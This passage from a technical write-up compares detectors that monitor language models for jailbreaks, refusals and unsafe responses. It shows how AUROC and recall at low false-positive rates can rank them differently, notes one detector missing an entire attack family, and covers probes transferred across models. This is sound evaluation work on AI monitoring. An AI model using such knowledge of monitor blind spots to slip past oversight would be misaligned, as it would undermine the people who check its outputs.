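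MTK's lead in AUROC is less certain than the probe's lead on the other metric. MTK's published random seeds ranked first among about 50 on Llama-3 and Mistral, so other seeds would give lower AUROCs. On Llama-3, MTK leads the probe by only 0.024. With a typical seed, the probe might have ranked higher on both metrics.

Averaging recall over attack families can also reverse a ranking. At the 1% setting on Llama-2, windowed perplexity has a higher mean recall than MTK (17% against 12.5%), although its AUROC is only 0.57 and MTK's is 0.94. This is because perplexity detects every prompt in the SAA family, while MTK detects none. Without that family, MTK leads by 14% to 10%. The ranking at this setting therefore depends on whether the attacker uses SAA, which an operator can't learn from a benchmark average.

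### Training for part of the curve

If metrics disagree about which detector is best, one can train for the metric that matters. When Gao trained the refusal detector for partial AUC up to a 10% false-positive rate, its AUROC fell but its recall at the 10% setting rose. It caught 16 more of the 491 refusals and gave 10 fewer false positives on the 493 requests that the model did not refuse. The gain in recall is modest, about 1.3 standard errors if the two recalls are treated as coming from separate samples. Both versions were tested on the same requests, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

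The version trained for false-positive rates up to 5% missed about 70 more refusals than the original detector at the 5% setting. A narrower range leaves fewer negatives to learn from, because the objective compares the positives only with the highest-scoring 5% of the negatives. A detector can fit quirks of this small group without improving on new texts. Gao does not establish whether this was the cause.

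The same paper contains a reversal that is probably noise. On the high-stakes benchmark, the activation probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the word-based detector and caught more cases at the 5% setting, 50% against 38%. At the 10% setting the order reversed, with the probe catching 65% and the word-based detector 67%. Gao resampled the test data by medical specialty to get a confidence interval for each difference. The interval for the probe's recall minus the word-based detector's runs from −15 to +17 percentage points at the 10% setting and from −4 to +36 at the 5% setting, so both include zero. The combined detector's 26-point lead over the word-based detector at the 5% setting has an interval from 15 to 43 points, so that difference is real.

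### A stricter metric that widened the gaps

In some comparisons a stricter metric makes the better method look better still. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on one language model works on another. Two models' activations can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and their entries have no shared meaning. Bakker and Louizos therefore joined the activations from all layers into one long vector and replaced it with its angles to the vectors of 300 or 600 fixed "anchor" texts:

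angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

Every model processes the same anchor texts, so the first entry always measures closeness to the first anchor text. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore be used on another's without labels from the new model. As a control, ordinary probes were transferred between two models whose activations have the same length, and these performed at chance.

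Transferred probes ranked below probes trained on the target model itself on both AUROC and recall at 10% FPR, but the gap was larger in recall. The recall gap was largest for judging which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question is correct and for detecting unsafe responses.

Much of that widening comes from the scales of the two metrics. The next table lists the AUROCs that Bakker and Louizos report, along with the recall that normally distributed scores with equal variance would give at 10% FPR. The last two columns are calculated rather than measured.

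| Task | AUROC, same model | AUROC, transferred | Recall if normal, same model | Recall if normal, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two answers | 0.891 | 0.731 | 68% | 34% |
| BeaverTails, unsafe responses | 0.949 | 0.864 | 85% | 61% |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe responses | 0.875 | 0.836 | 63% | 54% |
| Correctness of maths solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 | 50% | 42% |

On BeaverTails, a loss of 0.085 in AUROC corresponds to a loss of 24 points in recall, with no change in the shape of the curves. The choice of metric also affects how well the probe appears to transfer. The transferred probe keeps 81% of the same-model probe's margin above chance in AUROC, but in this calculation it would keep only 68% of the margin in recall.

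It makes sense that the direction of the difference held here. The probes are all linear classifiers on the same kind of input, so their ROC curves probably have similar shapes, and curves of the same shape at different heights need not cross. A 10% false-positive rate is also far less demanding than 1%. The BeaverTails figures are based on very few positives, since each model had about 200 test responses and between 2% and 12% of all its responses were unsafe, which leaves roughly 4 to 24 to detect.

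### When a reversal is likely and when it is noise

If detectors' scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, the detector with the higher AUROC also has the higher recall at every false-positive rate, so the ranking is the same under both metrics. The ranking can reverse only if the ROC curves have different shapes. With normally distributed scores and equal standard deviations, a detector needs an AUROC of 0.95 to catch 50% of positives at 1% FPR. It needs 0.98 if the positives' standard deviation is half that of the negatives, but only 0.85 if it is twice as large. One detector can therefore lead another by 0.1 in AUROC and still have the same recall at 1% FPR if their score distributions differ.

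ROC curves are most likely to differ in shape between detectors that work in different ways. The judge with three ratings, the SAE feature that is zero for most texts, and MTK, which detects unusual patterns relative to a set of reference prompts, all produce scores unlike those of a linear probe. Two linear probes that differ only in random seed or regularisation will seldom have curves with very different shapes, though the curves may be so close that chance decides their order at any one point. Agreement with the AUROC ranking also depends on the false-positive rate. In the jailbreak data, the average rank correlation with AUROC was 0.9 at a 5% false-positive rate and about 0.7 at 1%.

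Sample size determines how large a difference between two detectors must be to be statistically significant. The next table gives the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed scores, AUROCs around 0.92, equal numbers of positives and negatives, and independent errors.

| Examples per class | Gap in AUROC | Gap in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.025 | 18 points |
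| 1,000 | 0.017 | 13 points |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 4 points |

Testing both detectors on the same texts usually makes smaller gaps detectable, because a difficult text tends to affect both. To measure the gap, an evaluator can resample the test set many times, including the negatives that set the threshold, and compute the difference in recall between the detectors on each resample. The resampling should draw whole conversations, tasks or attack families if the rows within them resemble each other. If the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, the ranking is unresolved at that false-positive rate, and cost or stability across seeds is a better reason to choose a detector than its rank.
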